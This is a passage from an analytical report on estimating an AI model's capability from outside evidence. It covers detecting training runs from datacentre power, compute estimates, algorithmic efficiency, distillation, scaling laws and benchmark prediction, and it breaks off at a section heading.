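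*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that searches for this rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. It was tested on simulated data centers in which one job accounted for 90% of the peak power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector used five minutes of readings to classify the main job as training or serving users. It caught at least 96% of the training runs and raised false alarms in 1% of the other cases. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the frequency typically wandered by 0.4 cycles per second.

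The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, so electricity bills and hourly grid records are useless here. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so with a false-alarm rate of 1% per period, a site that only served users would set off about three alarms a day. An inspector would therefore have to look for repeated alarms.

The main weakness is that all the data are synthetic. The researchers built their own model of serving users and had no measurements from a real facility with many chips. The detector responds to periodic loads rather than to training specifically, so other equipment with a similar cycle can also trigger it.

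Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used real measurements, but from a single chip. He recorded 23.4 hours of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 while it idled, served a small language model (168 million parameters), or trained it. He then fitted a detector only to the permitted work, idling and serving, so that it would flag anything else. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a continuous test, it found all 188 training episodes placed among other work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

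The detector depends on a complete recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the detector signaled an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. He also summarizes two other studies from 2026 that trained their detectors on labeled examples instead. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training from a chip's electrical current with 97% accuracy, including on families of models absent from the labeled examples. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of GPU, using readings from the chips' own sensors.

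The accuracy figures are high, but they come from single chips or from a simulation, whereas the example campus has 144,000 chips. These methods also all require access to the site or its supply lines, so they would suit an inspector under an international agreement better than an analyst with satellite images. An inspector could use them to find out when a large training job started and stopped, which would replace most of the guesswork about dates, but would still not know which model the job was for. Nor would the inspector know whether it was the final run or a large experiment, since experiments also involve training.

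### The estimate for the example campus

The example assumes that the training run used half of the campus for 100 days:

2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s × 0.5 × 100 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP

The assumptions of half the campus and 100 days are close to Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5. It estimated that the run used between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's chips at the time and lasted 90 to 165 days. Half the campus for 100 days is about 14% of its capacity for a year, which is high compared with a developer's average site. If a developer spent half its computing on R&D and a tenth of that on final training runs, those runs would use an average of 5% of each site's capacity, or about 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP at this campus. The example uses 14% because a developer is more likely to put its main run on a large, modern campus than on an average one.

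The assumed 80% error factor is 4, and it covers three uncertainties. The share of the site could plausibly be wrong by a factor of 3, from a sixth of the campus to the equivalent of one and a half campuses if another site took part. A factor of 2 for the duration allows for 50 to 200 days. The boundary of the run deserves a factor of about 1.5. For instance, if reinforcement learning took half of the 100 days and achieved 10% of peak speed instead of 35%, the total would fall to 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP. If these errors are independent, they combine to a factor of 3.9. (The calculation squares the logarithm of each factor, adds the squares, and converts the square root of the sum back into a factor.)

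| Error factor | Low end (FLOP) | High end (FLOP) | When it would be reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^27 | The tenant is known, and statements or documents date the run |
| 4 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 4.3 × 10^27 | The tenant is known and probably trained a flagship model there |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 6.5 × 10^27 | The tenant or the purpose of the campus is uncertain |

The ranges treat the campus's speed as known and use the unrounded estimate of 1.08 × 10^27 FLOP. A run at the high end for a factor of 4 would take the entire campus 200 days, which is long but possible. For a factor of 6 it would take 300 days, so a run of that size would almost certainly have used other campuses as well. The low ends are easier to reach, because a developer can always choose a smaller run. A run the size of GPT-5's would occupy the whole campus for little more than two days, and the estimate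 of 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP would then be about 22 times too high.

A factor of 4 is therefore reasonable only if the campus hosted a flagship run that made heavy use of it. If the tenant used the campus as Anthropic planned to use Colossus 1, the correct share is zero, which lies outside every range in the table. The observer should separately state the probability of this case and the reasons for believing that any large run took place there.

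## Allowing for algorithmic efficiency

The example run used about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, but two developers who train with that much compute can produce very different models. The observer therefore uses algorithmic efficiency to convert training compute into effective compute, relative to a reference model.

The information the observer needs depends on when the reference model came out. If it is two years old, the observer needs to know how fast efficiency has improved since then. If it came out in the same month as the new model, that rate doesn't matter, but one developer may still have had better methods or data than the other. People often confuse progress across the field with differences between developers, but either can be large while the other is small.

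### Two ways to estimate the annual gain

Researchers usually state the rate of algorithmic progress as a factor per year. At 3x a year, a developer needs a third as much compute to reach the same capability as it would have needed a year earlier.

In the simpler method, a researcher picks a narrow band of capability, finds the first model that reached it, and then looks for later models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The researcher draws a line through these models on a graph, and its slope gives the annual gain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried this with ten bands and found gains of 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. One band gave 3x and the next one up gave 400x. A line could pass through as few as three models, so a single unusual model could change its slope a lot.

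Comparing models from different developers can overstate the rate of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. It is more likely that OpenAI was already more efficient than xAI than that algorithms improved fivefold in a month, a rate that would compound to a factor of about 240 million (5^12) in a year.

The researcher Aaron Scher estimated efficiency gains by fitting trend lines to models from 2023 to 2025. The median slope was 16x a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60x.

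The alternative is a statistical model that uses all the data at once. Ho and colleagues first combined the results of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one capability score per model. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the effect of compute on capability and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To measure k, they used families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same methods and data. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The annual gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x.

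This result depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve Llama models. If k is small, extra compute explains little of the observed improvement, so better algorithms and data must explain more. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4x a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a k of 0.12 and a gain of 20x. Estimating k from every model with known compute gives 0.22 and a gain of only 2.7x a year. The 2.7x is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so this estimate of k includes some of the gains from the algorithms.

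The best-known estimate, about 3x a year, comes from an older paper with the same first author, Anson Ho. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covers models from 2012 to 2023 and summarizes that period well, but it provides little evidence about the years since. In February 2026, Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI's newsletter and gave his own best guess, in which he also tried to include post-training.

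| Estimate | Method | Annual gain | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper | Statistical model | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%, with updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, main result | Statistical model | 6x | 1x to 50x across Llama families |
| Ho and colleagues, simple regression | Statistical model | 20x | 7x to 40x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, check | Lines | 10x | 2x to 400x across capability bands |
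| Scher | Lines | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x (80%, around his own guess of 20x) |
| Ho, February 2026 | Judgment | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

### Why the rate is so uncertain

Parker Whitfill, an economist, raised a serious objection to the 2024 paper. Its statistical model assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time, which Ho now agrees is false. If the more efficient developers also train the largest models, the paper's method attributes some of the effect of their efficiency to compute and so underestimates progress, while it overestimates progress if they train smaller models. Ho says the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate, which on a logarithmic scale would mean a gain of about 1.13x a year instead of 3x.

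Measuring k within one family of models, as Ho and colleagues do, avoids only part of this problem, because the annual rise in b still comes from comparing models by different developers.

Most of the estimates also mainly reflect pre-training, because developers publish very little about how much compute post-training takes. The roughly tenfold saving from early reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, came in a single jump, so an annual rate doesn't describe it very well.

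Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that the leading companies report with benchmarks they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But with a k of 0.168, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of 2 in compute.

Ho still thinks that efficiency improves severalfold each year. Different methods support this, as does an estimate of about 4x a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a direct comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad exam with the same training compute, which implies a similar gain of 2x to 5x a year. The agreement between the statistical studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they use many of the same models and the same uncertain compute figures.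 Ho says that his 10x estimate might change from day to day, and the range of 2x to 50x is more useful than that single number.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

All of these methods assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested that assumption by training small models with old and new algorithms.

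One study compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced from 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly easy target for the loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Most of the improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 together reduced the compute needed by a modest factor that stayed about the same at every size tested.

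The researchers then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023. They estimated a total gain of 3,360x since 2012:

- 352x from replacing LSTMs with Transformers
- 3.7x from a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of data, which developers adopted after 2022
- about 2.6x from everything else they counted

Only the last of these stays the same at every scale. The 2024 paper estimated a gain of 22,000x over the same years, so the experiments account for most of that gain on a logarithmic scale and leave a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

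The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters and used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 is extrapolated five orders of magnitude beyond the data. A small error in the slopes makes a large difference at that distance. When the researchers changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The example run is another five orders of magnitude beyond the 2023 result.

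If this account is right, much of the measured progress came from making Transformers bigger, not from new ideas. The measured growth rate would then depend heavily on the choice of reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary Transformers. An observer whose reference is a recent Transformer should not apply a growth rate that comes mostly from comparisons with LSTMs.

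### The case for better data

A rival explanation is that most of the progress came from data. Early developers trained on barely filtered web pages, while later ones filter heavily, pay experts to write material and use other models to generate text aimed at particular skills. The researcher Beren Millidge made this case in detail, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, builds on it. The essay estimates that changes to the core algorithms, apart from the Transformer itself and the right settings for it, have improved efficiency by less than 10x in total since 2018.

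As a check, the essay looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Training nanochat cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a ratio of about 600. The essay guesses that this could break down into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better algorithms, 2.5x from software that makes better use of the chips, and 8x from better data. The algorithms and data together would give 40x over seven years, or only about 1.7x a year.

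An observer could also count the same improvement twice. Better software for the chips raises utilization, and chips with faster 8-bit arithmetic raise peak speed. The estimate for the example campus already includes both, so the observer should not count them again as algorithmic efficiency. The essay suggests that some of the gains in Amodei's 4x a year are of this kind.

The evidence for data is indirect too. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which one newer dataset reportedly made training 10x more efficient, but most of the older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew had learned from larger ones, and still found a gain of 6x a year. Ho concludes that both data and scale matter, but thinks data better explains the past year, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

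Outsiders could more easily allow for efficiency gains if the gains came mainly from published algorithms, because every developer could use them. If data matters most, two companies with identical data centers could differ in efficiency by a large factor, because developers keep their data private.

### How much models of the same age differ

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured these differences for 809 language models. They used the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and fitted this equation:

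log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log10(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers, after a correction for guessing. Ten times as much compute raises them by 0.79. The period term measures progress that all developers share, the developer term measures a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder is specific to the individual model.

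Dividing any of the last three terms by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts the term into a compute factor. For example, the developer term for Microsoft is 1.41, which means its models performed as if they had used about 61 times as much compute as those of small developers in the same period. The factor for DeepSeek was only 2.3.

The period term gives a 7.5x gain between early 2023 and late 2024. The midpoints of those two periods are 1.6 years apart, so the gain averages about 3.5x a year, which fits the lower estimates of the rate. But in the regression, the whole gain appears by the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, with none afterwards.

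The largest developers are much closer to one another than the 61x figure suggests. The same conversion gives between 5x and 13x for Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. For Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, the standard error is almost as large as the estimate, so the data can't show whether these three were more efficient than small developers.

Differences between individual models matter more for an observer who already knows the developer. Among models from the ten main developers, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between the 10th and 90th percentiles, after allowing for developer and period. In a separate analysis of MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the gap was 186-fold.

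These percentiles give an 80% error factor, since 80% of the models lie between them. If the typical model is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, each percentile differs from it by a factor of √41, or about 6.4. For mathematics, the factor is √186, or about 13.6.

### What else is in the 41-fold gap

The remainder in a regression contains everything that the other terms leave out. A company may specialize one model in programming and another in general knowledge, and a general-knowledge test will make the first look inefficient. Many entries are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, with the same recorded compute but different post-training. The developer term is also constant over time, so if a company improves faster than its competitors, that improvement ends up in the remainder.

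Some of the gap comes from errors in the compute figures. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from parameters and tokens, and for large proprietary models they had to use outside estimates of both. For GPT-4.5, this gave 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4 × 10^27), which is about 60 times the low-precision figure on Epoch AI's list. It is also seven times what the run would have used if its chip count and duration were at the high ends of Epoch AI's ranges and the chips ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

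The figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, seems to count all of the model's parameters. Counting only those active for each token would divide its compute by about 18 and make the model look that much more efficient. Counting them all may partly explain why DeepSeek's factor is so low.

Correcting such errors would probably narrow the gap, but other corrections would widen it. The conversion into compute factors assumes that a tenfold increase in compute always adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Among the larger half of the main developers' models, it added only 0.47. If the scores of large models vary as much as those of all models, the same spread would correspond to a compute gap of more than 500-fold. That half contains only 61 models, so the 0.47 figure is uncertain.

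The data end in March 2025. They exclude reasoning models because those models' results also depend on how much computing they use to answer. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training. No comparable analysis covers the models that a 300 MW campus full of GB200 chips would train, so the estimate has to use 6.4 instead.

### Why compute still explains most of the frontier

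In the same paper, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which seems to contradict all this. Their example is the rise in the best MMLU-Pro score from 30% for Llama 2 70B in 2023 to 85% for GPT-4.5 in 2025. The log-odds rose by 2.5. More compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between OpenAI and Meta 0.3, while the unexplained remainder for GPT-4.5 subtracted 1.3.

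The negative remainder suggests that GPT-4.5 was an inefficient model, but the compute figure could also be wrong. With the 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's list and the same coefficients, compute would contribute only about 1.5, and the remainder would be close to zero. Compute would still be the largest contribution, but by a much smaller margin.

Both findings can be true because they come from comparing different models. From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, compute grew 5,000-fold by the paper's figures, or 80-fold by Epoch AI's. Either increase is much larger than a typical difference in efficiency. Models of similar size differ little in compute, so efficiency determines which is better.

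Suppose that two models of the same age each have an error factor of 6.4 for efficiency, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The smaller run would have more effective compute less than 2% of the time if the larger run used 80 times as much compute, and about 30% of the time if it used three times as much. An observer can therefore be fairly confident that a model from the example campus is better than one trained with a hundredth of the compute, but can't rank it against a model from a campus half the size.

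Efficiency matters more below the frontier. The main developers cut the compute needed for a modest score of 15% on MMLU-Pro by a factor of 50 in about two years. With small developers included, the factor was close to 8,000. A small campus can therefore produce a model that would once have required a very large campus.

### Distillation

Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can produce a good model from a small training run. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Counting only its own training run, DistilBERT was more than 30 times as efficient as BERT. But this method required training BERT first, and the two runs together used 103% as much compute as BERT alone.

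The larger model's training run may have taken place a year earlier on another campus. An outside observer could have accurate satellite images and chip counts for the second campus and still greatly underestimate the model's capability. A factor of 30 is well beyond an error factor of 6.4.

Distillation is less useful for building the most capable model, because a better model has to exist first. It is therefore a smaller concern for a flagship training run than for the models a developer releases afterwards. The distinction isn't always clear, though. Ho thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. Developers seldom say which of their models are distilled, so even researchers who try to exclude distilled models from their data can't be sure they have succeeded.

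### How an estimate ages

The uncertain rate of progress matters whenever the reference model is older than the new one. Ho's range is 2x to 50x a year, so an observer who assumes 10x could be wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction after one year. If the true rate stays at 2x or 50x, the error reaches a factor of 25 after two years.

| Age of the reference model | Efficiency gain at 10x a year | Range at 2x to 50x a year | Error factor |
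|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8x | 1.2x to 2.7x | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 3.2x | 1.4x to 7.1x | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 10x | 2x to 50x | 5 |
| 2 years | 100x | 4x to 2,500x | 25 |

The error grows this fast because the estimated rate of efficiency improvement is assumed to be off by the same factor every year. If efficiency instead rose quickly in some years and slowly in others, with each year independent of the rest, the errors would partly cancel and the factor after two years would be just under 10. But most of Ho's uncertainty is about the long-run rate, so assuming a constant yearly error is safer.

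An estimate of a campus's capability also goes out of date as algorithms improve, even if the campus doesn't change. Suppose an observer works out how much compute a certain capability requires and concludes that a campus is too small to reach it. After two years of algorithmic progress at 10x a year, that capability would require only a hundredth as much compute.

### The estimate for the example campus

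The example uses a reference of the same age as the new model, so it needs no correction for progress over time. It assumes that the new model is as efficient as a typical one from its developer, which makes the relative efficiency 1:

1.1 × 10^27 FLOP × 1 = 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute

The 80% error factor of 6.4 gives a range of 1.7 × 10^26 to 6.9 × 10^27 FLOP, treating the training compute itself as known. This error is larger than in any earlier step, including the factor of 4 for the share and length of the run. If the reference model were one year old, the further factor of 5 would raise the error factor for this step alone to about 12.

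A factor of 6.4 may be too wide for a flagship run. A developer will normally test its methods on smaller runs before training for 100 days on half a large campus, so it is less likely to end up with a very inefficient model than a team experimenting on a few hundred chips. For a narrow skill such as mathematics, 6.4 is too small, and the 13.6 from MATH Level 5 would be better. Neither figure covers a model distilled from a larger one trained elsewhere.

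## Predicting loss and task performance from training compute

The example run has an effective compute of about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. The remaining steps are to predict loss from effective compute and then task performance from loss. Scaling laws predict loss well, but task performance is much harder to predict, and some of the difficulty would remain even if the observer knew the compute exactly.

### The Chinchilla formula

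*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known scaling law, named after Chinchilla, a model that the team trained to test it. The team trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to their final losses:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because the preceding text doesn't always determine the next word. The term with N is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the term with D is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. Together, these two terms make up the reducible loss. The exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

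The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A computer finds them by adjusting all five until the predicted losses are as close as possible to the observed ones. A single search can get stuck on a poor fit, so the standard procedure runs 4,500 searches, one from each point on a grid of initial values (*Ambiguous Fits*, 2026).

### How loss falls with compute

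Training compute, C, is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget can make the model larger only by training it on less data. The split is best when a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much from its size as it would lose from the missing data. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

α × A ÷ N^α = β × B ÷ D^β

Replacing D with C ÷ 6N and solving for N shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best amount of data as C^(α/(α+β)). With these values in the formula, both reducible terms shrink at the same rate:

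reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.15. Ten times the compute therefore cuts reducible loss by about 30%, and halving reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the same derivation and notes that α and β are nearly equal in practice. Model size and data should then grow almost in proportion, so the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter at any scale.

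### What the replication changed

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot on a published graph, and its loss from the dot's color. This gave them 245 runs, five of which they excluded as outliers.

The original constants fitted these data badly, for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the search for the constants stop too early. They had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. Their interval for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was suspiciously narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

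The table applies both sets of constants to the example run, using the unrounded version of the original ones.

| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Exponent for compute | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss left after 10x compute | 70% | 66% |
| Reducible loss of the example run | 0.070 | 0.041 |
| Total loss of the example run | 1.763 | 1.858 |
| Total loss with a tenth of the compute | 1.793 | 1.879 |
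| Total loss with 10x compute | 1.742 | 1.844 |

The change in the exponent makes little difference over one order of magnitude. The irreducible loss matters more, because the two fits' estimates of it differ by 0.12, which is more than the example run's entire reducible loss under either fit. A scaling law is therefore much better at predicting how far loss will fall than at predicting its level. The level also depends on the text used to measure it, so 1.76 and 1.86 are not predictions for a modern model on modern data.

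Both fits also require extrapolating far beyond their data. For one of their two sets of models, Hoffmann and colleagues used fixed training budgets of at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and the example run is about 370,000 times larger. The formula covers only pre-training, so applying it to the whole 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP assumes that the run included no reinforcement learning.

An outside observer doesn't know how the developer split the training compute between model size and data either. Moderate departures from the best split waste little compute. By the replication's constants, a model a third of the best size, trained on three times the data, does about as well as a balanced model with a third less compute. Larger departures waste more. Gopher, an older model, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, and a balanced model could have matched its predicted loss with between a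 third and a half of its compute. This uncertainty belongs under algorithmic efficiency, whose error factor of 6.4 is already large enough to include it.

### Small errors in loss, large errors in ability

An error factor of k in compute becomes a factor of k^0.155 in reducible loss, so an error factor of 6.4 becomes 1.33. Reducible loss is only 2% to 4% of the total loss for the example run. Total loss would therefore vary by no more than 3% across the whole range from a tenth of the estimated compute to ten times the estimate.

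The formula shrinks real differences between models as much as it shrinks errors, so the smaller errors do not improve the estimate of capability.

Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on some difficult skill, and a better model raises the right token's probability from 10% to 90%. The loss at that token falls by 2.2, but the average falls by only 0.022, which is about how much the example run's loss would fall with ten times the compute, using the original constants. A drop this small could mean that the model has learned the skill, or that it has become very slightly better at everything.

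Gopher and Chinchilla show the effect in real models. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla's loss on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was 1.97, about 4% lower than Gopher's 2.05, though they warn that some of this difference may come from test text in Chinchilla's larger training set. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly and Gopher 60.0%, so Chinchilla made about a fifth fewer mistakes. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, Chinchilla got 65.1% right, compared with 54.4% for Gopher.

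METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85). Each unit of capability multiplies the horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. With their k of 0.168, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units and so makes the time horizon about four times as long. A tenfold error in compute would thus change the predicted loss by less than 2% but the predicted time horizon by a factor of about four.

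### The S-shaped relation between compute and scores

Benchmark scores cannot keep rising in a straight line, because they have a floor and a ceiling. Weak models score close to zero, or at the level of guessing. Scores then climb steeply as models become able to answer typical questions, and level off when only the hardest or faulty questions are left. Ho and colleagues describe this with an S-shaped curve for each benchmark:

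score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope s is steep if the questions are of similar difficulty and gentle if they vary a lot. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The effect of an error in compute therefore depends on where the model is on the curve. The MMLU-Pro results below use the coefficient of 0.79 from Mertens and colleagues.

| Predicted score | Score with 10x compute | Range for an error factor of 6.4 |
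|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 3% to 9% |
| 50% | 69% | 35% to 65% |
| 95% | 98% | 91% to 97% |

Scores above 90% do little to distinguish models, since many models of quite different ability would reach them. When every existing model scores near the floor, a curve that starts to climb at ten times today's compute fits the data about as well as one that starts at a thousand times. In 2024, Owen fitted S-shaped curves to public models from several families and found performance especially hard to forecast before models reach the steep part of the curve. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for the same reason.

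A single capability score also does not show what a developer specializes in, and neither does training compute. The S-shaped curves of Ho and colleagues fit well on average, with an R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. But several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

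Compute explains even less when the models come from many developers. In Mertens and colleagues' data, it accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among the main developers' models.

### Predicting scores from other scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided some of these problems. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on common benchmarks and looked for a few underlying abilities that could account for them. One general ability explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three abilities together explained about 97%. Within a family, the general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9), but families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute.

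Ruan and colleagues tested their method by fitting curves to the 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and predicting the scores of the 30 larger ones. They chose tasks on which earlier work had reported sudden jumps, such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. Predictions based on the underlying abilities were accurate, even where the smaller models had barely beaten guessing, while predictions based on training compute were much worse. They also published their curves in May 2024, and these remained accurate for newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

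In another test, they predicted how well the strongest models would do as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The predictions were close, but very few models were held out to test them, and on one of the two benchmarks GPT-4 was the only one.

These results show that task performance is more predictable than a plot against compute suggests. They are less useful to someone who has only satellite images, because the method needs the new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. Before release, the observer has no such scores and has to use compute, which predicts performance less well.

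### When predictions from loss fail

Loss is an unreliable predictor of performance on many tasks, though it may be better than compute for comparing model families because it reflects the developer's methods. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

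The text used to measure loss could reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web datasets, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on computer code. Results also differed between research groups. On a test of common sense, one study found a clean trend and another found that scores went up and down. Some of the disagreement came from study design, since one apparent lack of trend arose from testing too narrow a range of losses.

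Later work points to training data as one cause. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss corresponds closely to capability as long as the pre-training data stay the same, even if the developer changes the model's size or design. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that, for models with 14 to 600 million parameters, performance on every task followed a single curve as loss fell, whether the developers repeated the data or paraphrased it.

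This conflicts with the 39% figure less than it seems to, because a curve that always goes in one direction can still rise suddenly. Lourie and colleagues counted sudden rises as failures because nobody could have predicted them from small models. But performance on some of their tasks got worse as loss fell, which a single rising curve can't explain. The safest conclusion is that a developer who keeps the data fixed can often predict scores from loss, but an outsider knows neither the data nor the loss.

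Scoring rules cause some of the sudden jumps. If a task has ten steps and earns credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in 11% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds in 35%, and at 95% in 60%. A gradual improvement in the underlying skill therefore raises the score more than fivefold. Multiple-choice tests have a similar threshold, because a model gets no credit until it ranks the right answer above every wrong one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tests forecasts over an 18-fold increase in compute, cites this as a reason accuracy is hard to predict from loss. A smoother score helps in such cases. Other jumps may be real changes that occur at a particular loss, as *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes in its review of the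 evidence.

Developers can reduce the uncertainty by training a series of small models with the planned methods and data, and measuring the probability that each one assigns to the correct answers. They extrapolate that probability to the full run, then use an S-shaped curve to convert it into accuracy. Meta did this for Llama 3, and one version of the method needs only about 1% of the final model's compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task scores as a challenge.

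### What a given amount of compute can achieve

An outsider can more easily estimate how well the best models with a given amount of compute perform after post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,000 new ones. For each of six benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped boundary that 98% of the models at each level of pre-training compute should fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, the boundary is 83% for following instructions (IFEval), 56% for MMLU-Pro and 54% for difficult mathematics (MATH Level 5).

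They then fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the boundary kept rising, so an estimate based on older models would have been too low.

The boundary is more stable than the scores of base models not yet trained for use, which sometimes fall as compute rises. But an error of two percentage points matters, because if 96% of models fall below the boundary instead of 98%, twice as many exceed it as intended. Across all six benchmarks, the S-shaped boundary missed by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Accounting for compute was therefore a moderate improvement over the short periods and range of models tested.

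The boundary also shows the best scores possible, and most models fall short of it, so it is better suited to a cautious upper estimate than to predicting the most likely score. Applying it to the example campus would require another extrapolation, because the run is about a thousand times larger than 10^24 FLOP.

### What happens after pre-training

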